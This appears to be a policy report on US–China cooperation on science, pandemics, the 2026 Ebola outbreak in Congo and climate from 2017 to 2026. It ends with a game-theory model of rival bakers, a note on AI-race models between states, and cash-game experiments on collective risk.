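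When the agreement came up for renewal in August 2023, some Republicans in Congress wanted it to end because they thought joint research helped the Chinese army. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, and then let it lapse. In December 2024 the two sides signed a new five-year version, backdated to August 2024. It covers only basic research between government agencies and leaves out critical and emerging technologies. It also has new rules on researcher safety and two-way data sharing, and a procedure for settling disputes.

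The agreement had outlasted Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the first controls on AI chips and the US downing of a Chinese balloon in 2023. It survived partly because negotiators removed the subjects in which the two countries compete most. The narrower agreement amounted to coordinated action at best, and the second Trump administration soon made it less useful. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred Chinese institutions from its restricted databases of human health and genetic data. In May Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus research in China and several other countries.

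### The pandemic treaty and the American exit

In December 2021 the WHO's members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The hardest question was what poorer countries should get in return for sharing samples of new viruses. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, drug companies that join its sample-sharing scheme would give the WHO quick access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the members left the details to an annex and gave themselves another year to write it. No country could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

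China supported the agreement and promised the WHO $500 million over five years. The agreement imposed few obligations on Beijing, because it gives the WHO no power to inspect an outbreak without the government's consent and so would not have given inspectors access to Wuhan's laboratories or hospitals. Under Biden, American negotiators took part but resisted terms that might weaken drug patents. Trump withdrew them on his first day back in office. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, told the assembly that adopted the agreement that the text would preserve the WHO's failings, and accused the organisation of giving in to Chinese pressure.

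Also on his first day back, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. His order blamed the organisation for mishandling the pandemic and complained that China paid far less than the United States. A new president had cancelled his first withdrawal during the year's notice, but this one took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had provided $1.3 billion, about 12 per cent, of the WHO's budget for 2022 and 2023, according to News Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2026). To replace WHO membership, the administration planned agreements with individual countries, which would have to tell Washington of an outbreak within a day of detecting it.

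Rivalry with China was one reason the United States left the WHO, but leaving also made it harder for Americans to learn about outbreaks in China. In early 2020, US experts could get into the country only as part of a WHO mission.

### Ebola in Congo, 2026

On 5 May 2026 the WHO learned of an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where four health workers had died in four days. Ten days later a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, according to the WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). This rare species of Ebola has no approved vaccine or treatment. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May.

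The figures below come from the WHO's series of notices, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), except those for December, which come from Herriman's *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1* (2026). The last column is calculated from the case totals.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Deaths | New cases a week since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | – | WHO |
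| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | 400 | WHO |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 570 | WHO |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 500 | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 480 | WHO |
| 1 December | 12,484 | 6,162 | 440 | Herriman |

Congo's Ebola epidemic has slowed since August but is not under control. Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger. The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* reports that just 15 per cent of new patients in November were already known to health workers as contacts of earlier patients, and that the official death toll may be much too low in two of the worst-hit areas. Armed groups have attacked clinics and forced medical teams to leave. Uganda detected 20 cases and ended its own outbreak by August, while Kenya and Nigeria had a few cases in the autumn.

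### American money and Chinese experts

The Standard's *US to screen for Ebola at airports* (2026) reports that the first American measures were airport screening, a ban on most foreigners who had recently been in the affected countries, and $13 million in aid. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) finds that American funding arrived at least as fast as in earlier outbreaks, with $375 million pledged in the first two months. By October the American total had reached $887 million, more than two-fifths of the roughly $2 billion all donors had promised, according to ABC Color's *El G20 moviliza nuevos fondos por más de 470 millones de dólares* (2026). The latest part was to pay for treatment units, safe burials, protective equipment and contact tracing by local organisations.

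The United States had far fewer people to send than before. The administration had closed USAID in 2025, and American aid to Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, a campaigner told Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026). Truthout's *As Ebola Virus Spreads, We See the Terrifying Effects*, a fierce attack on the cuts, repeats an estimate by a group of former USAID staff that the United States had about 170 people from the US CDC and USAID on the ground in the Congolese outbreak of 2018. For May 2026 the group counted one person from the CDC and five from the State Department. The CDC said that about 25 people worked in its Congo office. That number may include Congolese employees and people far from the outbreak, but even 25 is a small fraction of the 170 estimated for 2018.

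China sent three small teams. The first reached Kinshasa on 2 June for three months, with five specialists in fields from epidemiology to traditional Chinese medicine. *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (Nyabiage, 2026) reports that the outbreak was spreading through a region where Chinese companies have large mining investments. According to the same article, the team was to advise those companies as well as local hospitals. A second team of five followed in early July and a third on 1 August. Members of the third trained village health workers to recognise Ebola and suggested simpler ways to report cases, according to Global Times' *Chinese medical experts share frontline experience in tackling Africa’s second-largest Ebola outbreak* (2026).

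China also gave Africa CDC $2 million, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC commends China's timely solidarity, strong partnership in fight against Ebola* (2026). The Chinese government also sent emergency aid to Congo and supplies to Uganda, though their value is unclear, and Chinese mining companies in Congo added $1 million in September. Even if the government's aid to the two countries was worth $40 million, China gave less than a twentieth of what the United States promised. It also sent far fewer people than it had sent to West Africa.

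### No sign of joint work

No evidence has emerged that Americans and Chinese worked together against this outbreak, either in Congo or between Washington and Beijing. Official statements and news reports published between May and early December, where such work would most likely appear, do not mention any. The U.S. Department of State's *Ebola Response Update* (2026), issued in August, names the governments of Congo, Uganda and other countries in the region as partners. Chinese officials and state media mention the Congolese authorities, the WHO, Africa CDC and the Red Cross. *Second batch of China medical expert teams to head to DRC* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the second team's leader on his plans for regular contact with the WHO. The United States had left the WHO four months before the outbreak, and U.S. CDC staff needed a waiver to discuss Ebola with it.

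Americans and Chinese may still have met at briefings in Kinshasa, since low-level contacts often go unreported. But a joint laboratory or shared airlift would have been hard to miss, and both governments were eager to publicise such efforts in 2014.

Around the end of September the United States, which held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, called a meeting of the group's foreign ministers about Ebola. Nine other donors promised new money, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and the World Bank. China, also a G20 member, was not among them. The United States was evidently still willing to raise money with other governments, and China may simply have had nothing new to offer.

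When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named infectious diseases as one of several areas where the two countries could work together. Trump was in Beijing the week Congo confirmed the Ebola outbreak, and the two met again in September 2026. Neither government's account of its Ebola aid mentions a health commitment from either 2026 meeting.

### Two epidemics, twelve years apart

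Ebola threatened the United States and China about as much in 2026 as in 2014. Both epidemics were in poor African countries and put Chinese workers and investments at risk, and neither was likely to cause a large outbreak in America or China. The 2026 epidemic was in some ways more frightening, because there was no approved vaccine for it and it spread faster at first than any earlier Ebola outbreak. If the strength of the threat decided how much the two governments cooperated, they should have cooperated about as much in 2026 as they had in West Africa.

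Cooperation in 2014 relied on White House staff who took requests to Beijing and on health officials who already knew one another. By 2026 much of that network was gone. The National Security Council's biosecurity directorate lost its last director in mid-2025, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*, and the White House's pandemic office was empty. A White House spokesman denied that the country was less able to respond and pointed to the money and equipment it had sent, but that aid doesn't replace an official whose job is to telephone the Chinese ambassador.

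The comparison has limits because Ituri was more dangerous for foreign teams than Monrovia, and the US CDC's worst-case forecast in 2014 had put both governments under greater pressure to act. China also sent so little in 2026 that the Americans had little to coordinate with.

The Congolese outbreak of 2018 helps separate the effect of institutions from that of the wider relationship. The United States still had USAID and its seat at the WHO then, but relations with China were getting worse and the two countries did not work together. In 2026 their leaders were on better terms, with a trade truce and two summits, but many of the institutions were gone, and again there is no sign of joint work. Three outbreaks are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the cooperation of 2014 depended on both leaders who wanted it and officials who could arrange it, and that a shared disease threat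 was not enough when either was missing.

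## What became of climate cooperation, 2017–2026

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, the United States and China arguably cooperated more closely on climate change than on any other subject. They had joined the Paris Agreement together four months earlier, and their negotiators had known each other for eight years. Their climate talks have since stopped three times. The United States abandoned them in 2017 and 2025, each time after a US election, and China suspended them in 2022 over Taiwan. Even so, China looks likely to keep both of its main promises from 2014, while the United States has missed its own.

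### Out of Paris and back, 2017–2021

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that it let China increase its emissions for another 13 years, and critics had made a similar complaint about the 2014 announcement. But no member could give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. The United States therefore remained a member until 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. On his first day in office, Joe Biden signed the papers to return, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program dates the return to 19 February 2021, 107 days after the country left.

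The two governments stopped working together on climate change for nearly four years. In 2014 Naomi Klein had hoped that Obama's successor would hesitate to offend China by dropping the American emissions target, but Trump dropped it anyway. Chinese officials criticised the decision but did not penalise the United States for it. In the trade war that followed, they bargained over tariffs and soya beans rather than emissions.

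The American departure gave China an opportunity to look responsible. Xi had defended the Paris Agreement at Davos days before Trump's inauguration, and later that year China, Canada and the European Union began holding regular meetings of climate ministers. In September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China's emissions would peak "before 2030" rather than "around 2030", and that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060. In 2014 China had refused an American request for an earlier peak, but Xi made the target slightly earlier after the United States had stopped asking.

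The agreement on HFCs, the gases used in air conditioners, also survived. American chemical companies, which hoped to sell the substitutes, supported it. In December 2020 Trump signed a law to phase down the gases. China accepted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs in 2021. The US Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, after declaring that China should no longer count as a developing country.

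### An oasis in the desert

Biden made John Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie Zhenhua as Kerry's counterpart. In a joint statement issued in Shanghai in April 2021, they promised to cooperate on what it called the climate crisis. A month earlier, senior diplomats from the two countries had berated each other in front of television cameras in Alaska.

Kerry wanted to keep such quarrels out of the climate talks. His adviser Jonathan Pershing told Congress that the talks had avoided reports that Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were being forced to help make Chinese solar panels. Pershing described climate and human rights as "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", according to CNN (2021). Other parts of the US government did not treat the issues separately, and in June 2021 customs officers began to block imports of silicon products from a company in Xinjiang,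 the Uyghurs' home region.

On 1 September, while Kerry was in Tianjin to see Xie, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him by video link that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. According to the ministry's English text, reproduced in China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis in the relationship, but that if deserts surrounded the oasis, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". He also told Kerry to respond to the "two lists" of demands that China had given American diplomats in July, which included an end to sanctions on Chinese officials.

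This was loose linkage, because Wang did not say which demand Washington had to meet or what China would do in return. Kerry replied that "climate is not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). Another difficulty, according to a commentary for the Asia Society, was that Beijing doubted whether any American climate promise would outlast the next election.

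Even so, the talks continued, and three weeks after the Tianjin meeting Xi promised that China would build no new coal-fired power stations abroad. Kerry had pressed for this, but China was giving up little. Edmund Downie, a researcher at Columbia University, had already noted in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 2 September 2021* (2021) that China had financed no new foreign coal plants that year, so a ban would partly formalise "what's already happening".

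In November Kerry and Xie surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow with a second joint statement. China said it would write a national plan on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and reduce its coal use during its 2026–2030 five-year plan. Xi had already announced the coal goal at a summit Biden hosted in April. The two countries also agreed to set up a working group, which was to meet in the first half of 2022.

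### The suspension of August 2022

House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later, China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including illegal drugs and climate change. John Kerry, the US climate envoy, objected that China was punishing the whole world, especially poor countries, rather than the United States.

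China probably chose these subjects because Americans valued them more than it did and because suspending talks on them would do China little harm. Kerry's many trips and public appeals had shown how much Washington valued the climate talks, and Beijing could stop discussing methane without closing a factory. Exports to the United States employed millions of Chinese, and Beijing did not restrict them.

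The suspension lasted a little over three months. In October the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which made relations worse, but Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali on 14 November. The United States had made no visible concession on Taiwan, so the suspension showed China's anger but seems to have gained it nothing. By contrast, when China resumed cooperation on drugs a year later, Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory in return.

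The suspension also had no measurable effect on emissions. Chinese companies installed a record amount of solar power in 2022, and eleven days after the suspension Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in clean energy subsidies. Both governments were acting mainly on domestic plans that did not depend on Kerry and Xie meeting. The suspension did delay work that required both governments, above all the working group.

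In 2014–2016, by contrast, the climate talks had survived hacking charges, naval patrols and a tribunal ruling against China. A visit to Taiwan by such a senior American was more serious for Beijing than any of these. But the talks had also become something Americans asked for and Chinese officials could grant or withhold, whereas in 2014 Obama and Xi had both wanted a success to announce.

### Sunnylands and the second withdrawal

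Progress was slow in 2023. In February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and the US Secretary of State put off a trip to Beijing. Kerry visited Beijing in July and left without an agreement. While he was there, Xi told a conference that China alone would decide how and how fast it cut emissions.

The two envoys reached an agreement in November at Sunnylands, the Californian estate where Obama and Xi had made their first deal on HFCs ten years earlier. Kerry and Xie backed a goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, which both countries had already accepted at a G20 summit, and finally started the Glasgow working group. They expected emissions from power stations to peak and then fall meaningfully before the end of the decade. They also agreed that each country's 2035 target would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. The last promise was probably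 the most useful, because China's earlier headline targets had covered only CO2.

The Sunnylands agreement was coordinated action, and its language on renewables helped negotiators at the UN conference in Dubai a month later, where countries also agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. But the methane plan China published the same month as the agreement set no overall target, and China was approving new coal-fired power stations faster than at any time since 2015.

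Xie and Kerry both stepped down within a few months. Their successors met several times in 2024, and that December the Biden administration submitted an American target for 2035. Trump began the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The process took only a year this time, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). They included the 1992 UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement rests. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* reports that no other country has ever announced it would leave the convention. The official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February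 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. A later president who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement will first have to rejoin the convention, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

No other country has followed the United States out. The United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but Democratic governors and members of Congress went and promised that it would return to Paris "with humility", according to Business Standard's *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. The conference ended without an agreed text. The draft did not mention moving away from fossil fuels, apparently because of pressure from oil producers such as Saudi Arabia, and the European Union and several small island states rejected it, according to News.at's *China setzt nach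 Scheitern auf "unumkehrbare" Energiewende*. China called the move to green energy irreversible. Kerry and Xie had helped to bridge a similar gap in Dubai, but nobody can know whether American and Chinese envoys working together could have done so in Antalya.

### The promises of 2014 against the results

The best current estimate of American emissions in 2025, from the research firm Rhodium Group, is that they rose by 2.4 per cent and ended the year 18 per cent below their 2005 level. For China, *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) calculates CO2 emissions from official data on energy and cement. The share of Chinese energy from non-fossil sources comes from government statistics.

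| Promise in November 2014 | Result so far | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: emissions 26–28 per cent below 2005 by 2025 | 18 per cent below | Rhodium Group | Missed |
| China: CO2 peaks around 2030 | Roughly flat since March 2024 | Myllyvirta | Probably early |
| China: about 20 per cent non-fossil energy by 2030 | Nearly 20 per cent in 2024 | Chinese government | Almost certainly early |

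The American cut was 8 to 10 percentage points smaller than promised. Different ways of counting the carbon that forests absorb might change that by a point or two, far too little to close the gap. Trump's second term does not explain the failure either, because Rhodium Group found that his new policies had not yet had much effect on emissions. A cold winter and expensive natural gas caused most of the rise in 2025. Even without that rise, emissions would have been only about 20 per cent below the 2005 level.

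Most of the shortfall dates from earlier years. Rhodium Group's figures imply that emissions in 2019 were only about 13 per cent below 2005, when the path Obama had set out required nearly 16. Emissions from power stations fell quickly despite the loss of the Clean Power Plan, because cheap gas was displacing coal anyway. By 2025 power stations generated 64 per cent less electricity from coal than in 2007. But Levi had thought the target might require a 75 per cent cut in coal, and emissions from transport, buildings and factories fell much more slowly. The Inflation Reduction Act came too late to make much difference by 2025, and Congress repealed much of it that year.

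The United States may take a long time to reach its 2025 target. Rhodium Group's most pessimistic projection, published in July 2026, puts emissions only 27 per cent below 2005 levels by 2040, according to Semafor's *US emissions reductions fall short of Biden-era goals* (2026). There may never be an official figure for US emissions in 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency released its inventory for 2023 only after a freedom of information request, and Rhodium Group doubts that the current administration will produce another.

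China's goal of getting 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 is the clearest success. The non-fossil share roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and by 2024 it was rising by more than a percentage point a year, so it very likely passed 20 per cent in 2025.

The peak in China's emissions is less certain. Emissions rose by 0.8 per cent in 2024 and probably fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025, according to Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (2026). Year on year, they rose by 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1 per cent in the second. A change this small could easily reverse. China opened 30 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations in the first half of 2026, more than in the same period of any year since 2016, and had another 204 gigawatts under construction.

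China's emissions also seem to have stopped rising about six years earlier than the Tsinghua–MIT team expected in 2014, but at a higher level. The team thought China's newest policies would produce a peak of about 10 billion tonnes a year around 2030. Myllyvirta's figures for 2026 imply almost 11 billion tonnes a year, and some other counts are nearer 12. The level therefore seems closer to what the team expected under weaker policies.

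China has missed some of its other targets. It planned to cut its carbon intensity by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2025 but managed only 12 per cent, according to Semafor's *China emissions flat or falling for two years, study finds* (2026).

In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. The Reuters reporter Howe noted that this was China's first promise of an absolute cut. The target covers all greenhouse gases, as Xie had agreed at Sunnylands. By then the United States had abandoned its own 2035 target. But China did not say how high its peak would be, so higher emissions before 2030 would allow it to emit more in 2035.

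### Why China carried on alone

The American withdrawals are the closest thing to an experiment on whether the 2014 announcement led China to do more than it would have done anyway. If China had been limiting its emissions in exchange for American cuts, it would have had good reason to stop in 2017. Instead, it tightened its target date for peak emissions and built more wind and solar power than any other country in history. This strongly suggests that China made its main promises for its own reasons, as its plans from before the talks had indicated.

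Those reasons grew stronger after 2014. Beijing's smog was an embarrassment to the government, and the country imported most of its oil by sea, along routes that the US Navy could close in a war. The danger became real in 2026, when the war on Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In the second quarter, China's oil imports fell by 32 per cent and its oil consumption by about 9 per cent, yet travel within Chinese cities still increased. Myllyvirta estimates that electric vehicles saved 36 million tonnes of oil in the first half of the year, more than Britain uses in the same time. (China also drew on its large oil stocks, and drivers changed their habits.)

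Part of the reason was a housing slump that nobody had planned as climate policy. Chinese builders had put up far more flats than people wanted to buy, and construction began to collapse in 2021. Cement production was still falling by 9 per cent a year in mid-2026. In 2011, Berkeley Lab had predicted a levelling-off of this kind.

The announcement may still have helped by making China's goals harder to drop. China's record since 2017 also does not show what it would have done if the United States had stayed and kept pressing for more.

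American pressure might have mattered on coal. At Biden's summit and again in the Glasgow statement, China promised to reduce its coal use between 2026 and 2030. In the five-year plans it published in 2026, China said only that coal use would "enter a plateau", according to Myllyvirta. Electricity shortages in 2021 and the Hormuz crisis probably explain much of the retreat, but there was also no American envoy to object. China kept the promises it would have wanted to keep anyway, but the coal promise went beyond what suited its own industries, and it might not have made that promise without foreign pressure.

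### Solar panels, batteries and cars

In 2014 the two presidents could describe clean energy as a shared project, but by 2024 their governments treated it as one of the main industries in which they competed. By then China made more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its batteries, and had become the largest car exporter. Its companies had received large subsidies and had undercut one another so much that many were losing money.

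The United States had put duties on Chinese solar panels since 2012, and in 2018 Trump added a tariff on nearly all imported panels. In May 2024 Biden announced that tariffs on Chinese goods would rise from 25 to 50 per cent for solar cells, from 7.5 to 25 per cent for electric-car batteries, and from 25 to 100 per cent for electric cars. He had already made most cars with Chinese battery parts ineligible for an American tax credit. In January 2025 the Biden administration banned Chinese software from new cars, saying Beijing could use it to spy on drivers or disable their vehicles. China challenged the American subsidy rules at the World Trade Organization and restricted exports of graphite, rare earths and battery technology, on which Western manufacturers depended.

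Each measure had a defensible purpose. American officials feared that subsidised imports would destroy their own manufacturers and leave the country dependent on a rival, and there was good evidence of forced labour in Xinjiang. But the measures made it more expensive for Americans to stop burning fossil fuels. In 2024 solar panels cost more than twice as much in the United States as in most of the world. Battery and plug-in hybrid cars made up nearly 10 per cent of American car sales in 2025, compared with about half in China.

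A strategic concession on climate would have been easiest to recognise in clean energy. The United States could have accepted dependence on Chinese solar panels and electric cars to cut emissions faster, or China could have helped American companies catch up. Neither government did so, even in the years when Kerry and Xie got on well.

### The case for competition

Some people think this rivalry has done more for the climate than the joint statements. Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins made an early version of this argument in Foreign Affairs in 2021. They thought China's leaders would use climate talks to extract concessions on other matters and do little in return. They argued that the United States should therefore build a coalition with other rich countries, compete with China in clean technology and charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. Chinese exporters would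 then have to pollute less to keep their customers, even if relations between the two governments were poor.

Considerable evidence supports the part about technology. Chinese companies cut the price of solar panels to take sales from one another and from foreign competitors, and countries from Pakistan to South Africa have bought huge numbers of them without prompting from a climate summit. In the United States, supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act won votes by presenting it as a way to catch up with China, which was easier to argue for in Congress than sharing burdens with Beijing. There is also some evidence for the part about carbon charges. The European Union has adopted one, and in 2025 China extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the European charge covers.

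But competition can only drive down emissions that are profitable to cut. It gives nobody a reason to close a coal-fired power station that could run for another thirty years, and China has been building both coal and solar plants rapidly. In the first half of 2026, its grid wasted so much wind and solar power that emissions from power stations rose by 3 per cent. Methane from coal mines is a similar problem, since much of it is hard to sell.

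One side can also stop competing. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, and sales of electric cars fell sharply when the car credit expired in the autumn. Competition also leads to tariffs that keep the cheapest equipment out of the United States, which has the second-highest emissions. On balance, the record supports Erickson and Collins on technology. It gives less reason to think that competition alone can replace agreements on coal and methane, though US–China agreements did not achieve much on those either.

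### A deal on coal, September 2026

Trump and Xi did cooperate on energy when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, as Business Today's *US China trade deal* (2026) reports. Trump also urged Xi to make more petrol and other refined fuels to steady world markets.

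China has confirmed only part of this. Its official summary of the visit did not mention coal purchases, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields Coal-Buying Pledge As Tariff Talks Extend*. On 28 September a Chinese commerce ministry official said a planned round of tariff cuts would include American coal and make it easier to import in both years. Mint's *China’s ‘10 million tonnes’ US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026) points out that Beijing has not confirmed the amount.

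The purchase would restore an old trade. China bought about 12 million tonnes of American coal in 2024 and almost none after it imposed a 15 per cent tariff in February 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs. Ten million tonnes is about 2 per cent of China's coal imports but more than a tenth of what the United States exported in 2025. Burning it would release around 25 million tonnes of CO2, about 0.2 per cent of China's yearly emissions. Most of the American coal would probably replace coal from China or elsewhere, so the additional harm to the climate would be very small.

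The deal was useful to both leaders. Trump could present it to coal miners before the November elections, and China could buy something American without conceding anything on technology or Taiwan. China may also have had some need for the coal. Wang Ninghui, in *中國恢復採購美國煤炭，解誰的燃「煤」之急？*, an article for the Hong Kong news service etnet, notes that coal prices at a major Chinese port had risen by more than a third since January, after a mine explosion led to safety closures across Shanxi province. She also doubts that the promise would survive another quarrel. In 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods, including a lot of energy, and then bought far less.

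## Why cooperation held in some cases and failed in others

The United States and China cooperated more on Ebola, which was unlikely to kill many people in either country, than on Covid-19, which was killing people in both. In 2014 their scientists shared a laboratory in Sierra Leone to fight Ebola, whereas in 2020 the two governments argued about what to call the new coronavirus. A simple model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to explain why a greater threat does not reliably lead to more cooperation.

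### A model of two rivals

The two bakers on their street of timber houses can each race or hold back. Racing means leaving the oven burning unattended all night to sell bread earlier. If only one baker races, he gains A, the early trade, and the other loses L, the value of the customers who stop coming. If both race, neither gains A or loses L. If a fire burned down the street, each baker would lose D. The probability of such a fire is p₀ if neither races, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

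When both hold back, each expects to lose p₀D. A baker who breaks ranks and races expects A − p₁D instead. He has no reason to do this if −p₀D ≥ A − p₁D, which rearranges to:

A ≤ (p₁ − p₀)D

Mutual restraint is stable only if what a country gains by racing alone is no larger than the added risk of catastrophe multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would cause.

When both race, each expects to lose p₂D. A baker who stops will fall behind, but the fire becomes less likely, so he expects −L − p₁D. He will keep racing if −p₂D ≥ −L − p₁D, or:

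L ≥ (p₂ − p₁)D

Suppose A and L are both 10, D is 100, and there is no risk of fire unless somebody races. The table shows what one baker can expect at two levels of risk.

| What the bakers do | Lower risk: p₁ = 5%, p₂ = 10% | Higher risk: p₁ = 15%, p₂ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only he races | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Only his rival races | −10 − 5 = −15 | −10 − 15 = −25 |
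| Both race | −10 | −20 |

At the lower risk, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and a loss of 10 instead of 15 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and expect to lose 10 each, although they would have preferred to hold back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At the higher risk, a baker who expects his rival to hold back should do the same, because he would now lose 5 by racing alone. If he expects his rival to race, he should race too, since losing 20 is better than losing 25. This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, both holding back and both racing, so the higher risk makes restraint possible but not certain. With these numbers, a baker should hold back only if he thinks his rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

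Even extreme danger may not be enough, because both conditions depend on how much risk one more racer adds. If one racer made a fire 90 per cent likely and two made it 95 per cent likely, a baker whose rival was already racing would expect to lose 95 by joining in and 100 by holding back, so he would join in. Holding back is better whatever the rival does only if the second racer adds enough danger to outweigh the loss from falling behind.

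Restraint also fails if only one side believes in the higher risk. The unworried baker thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma, so he races. The frightened baker expects this and races too, because he would lose 20 by racing and 25 by holding back. Even two equally frightened bakers will race if each thinks the other is probably unworried.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results with a more detailed model of two states competing to build AI far more capable than people. Unlike a model of equal competitors, it allows one state to be ahead. The leader then becomes frightened enough to pause because it expects to win anyway, and the other state takes the chance to overtake it. A race is hardest to avoid when the two are level. Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when neither side is sure that the prize can be won.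 The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and its thresholds depend on assumed values, such as a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from racing.

The payoffs assigned in a game-theory model can determine whether it predicts cooperation. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI race is an assurance game. In their illustrative example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and racing alone only 2, a comparison that people who want to race would dispute. The titles of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and a 2026 forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggest opposite views on whether that model fits.

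### Experiments with students and money

Economists and biologists have tested parts of this reasoning with games played for cash. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the probability that they lost the rest of their money was 90 per cent in ten of the groups, 50 per cent in another ten and 10 per cent in the last ten.

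Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one group at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. Expected payoffs explain most of the difference. A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €36 at 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. Fear made the students pay more, as the model predicts. Yet half the groups at 90 per cent still failed, although all six members would have done far better by reaching the target.

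Those students knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but governments rarely do. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that players cooperated just as well when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. In a 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation collapses.

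In one experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip returned 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member would lose €15. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number lay in a range around 150, and a computer picked it at random after they had paid.

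An expensive chip cost its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the required number of chips could lie anywhere in a range of ten, buying one more cut the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That reduction was worth €1.50, more than the chip cost. If the range was 20, the same chip was worth only 75 cents. The benefit equals the cost at a range of 15.8 chips, and Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate below that point and fail above it.

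| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None | 18% |

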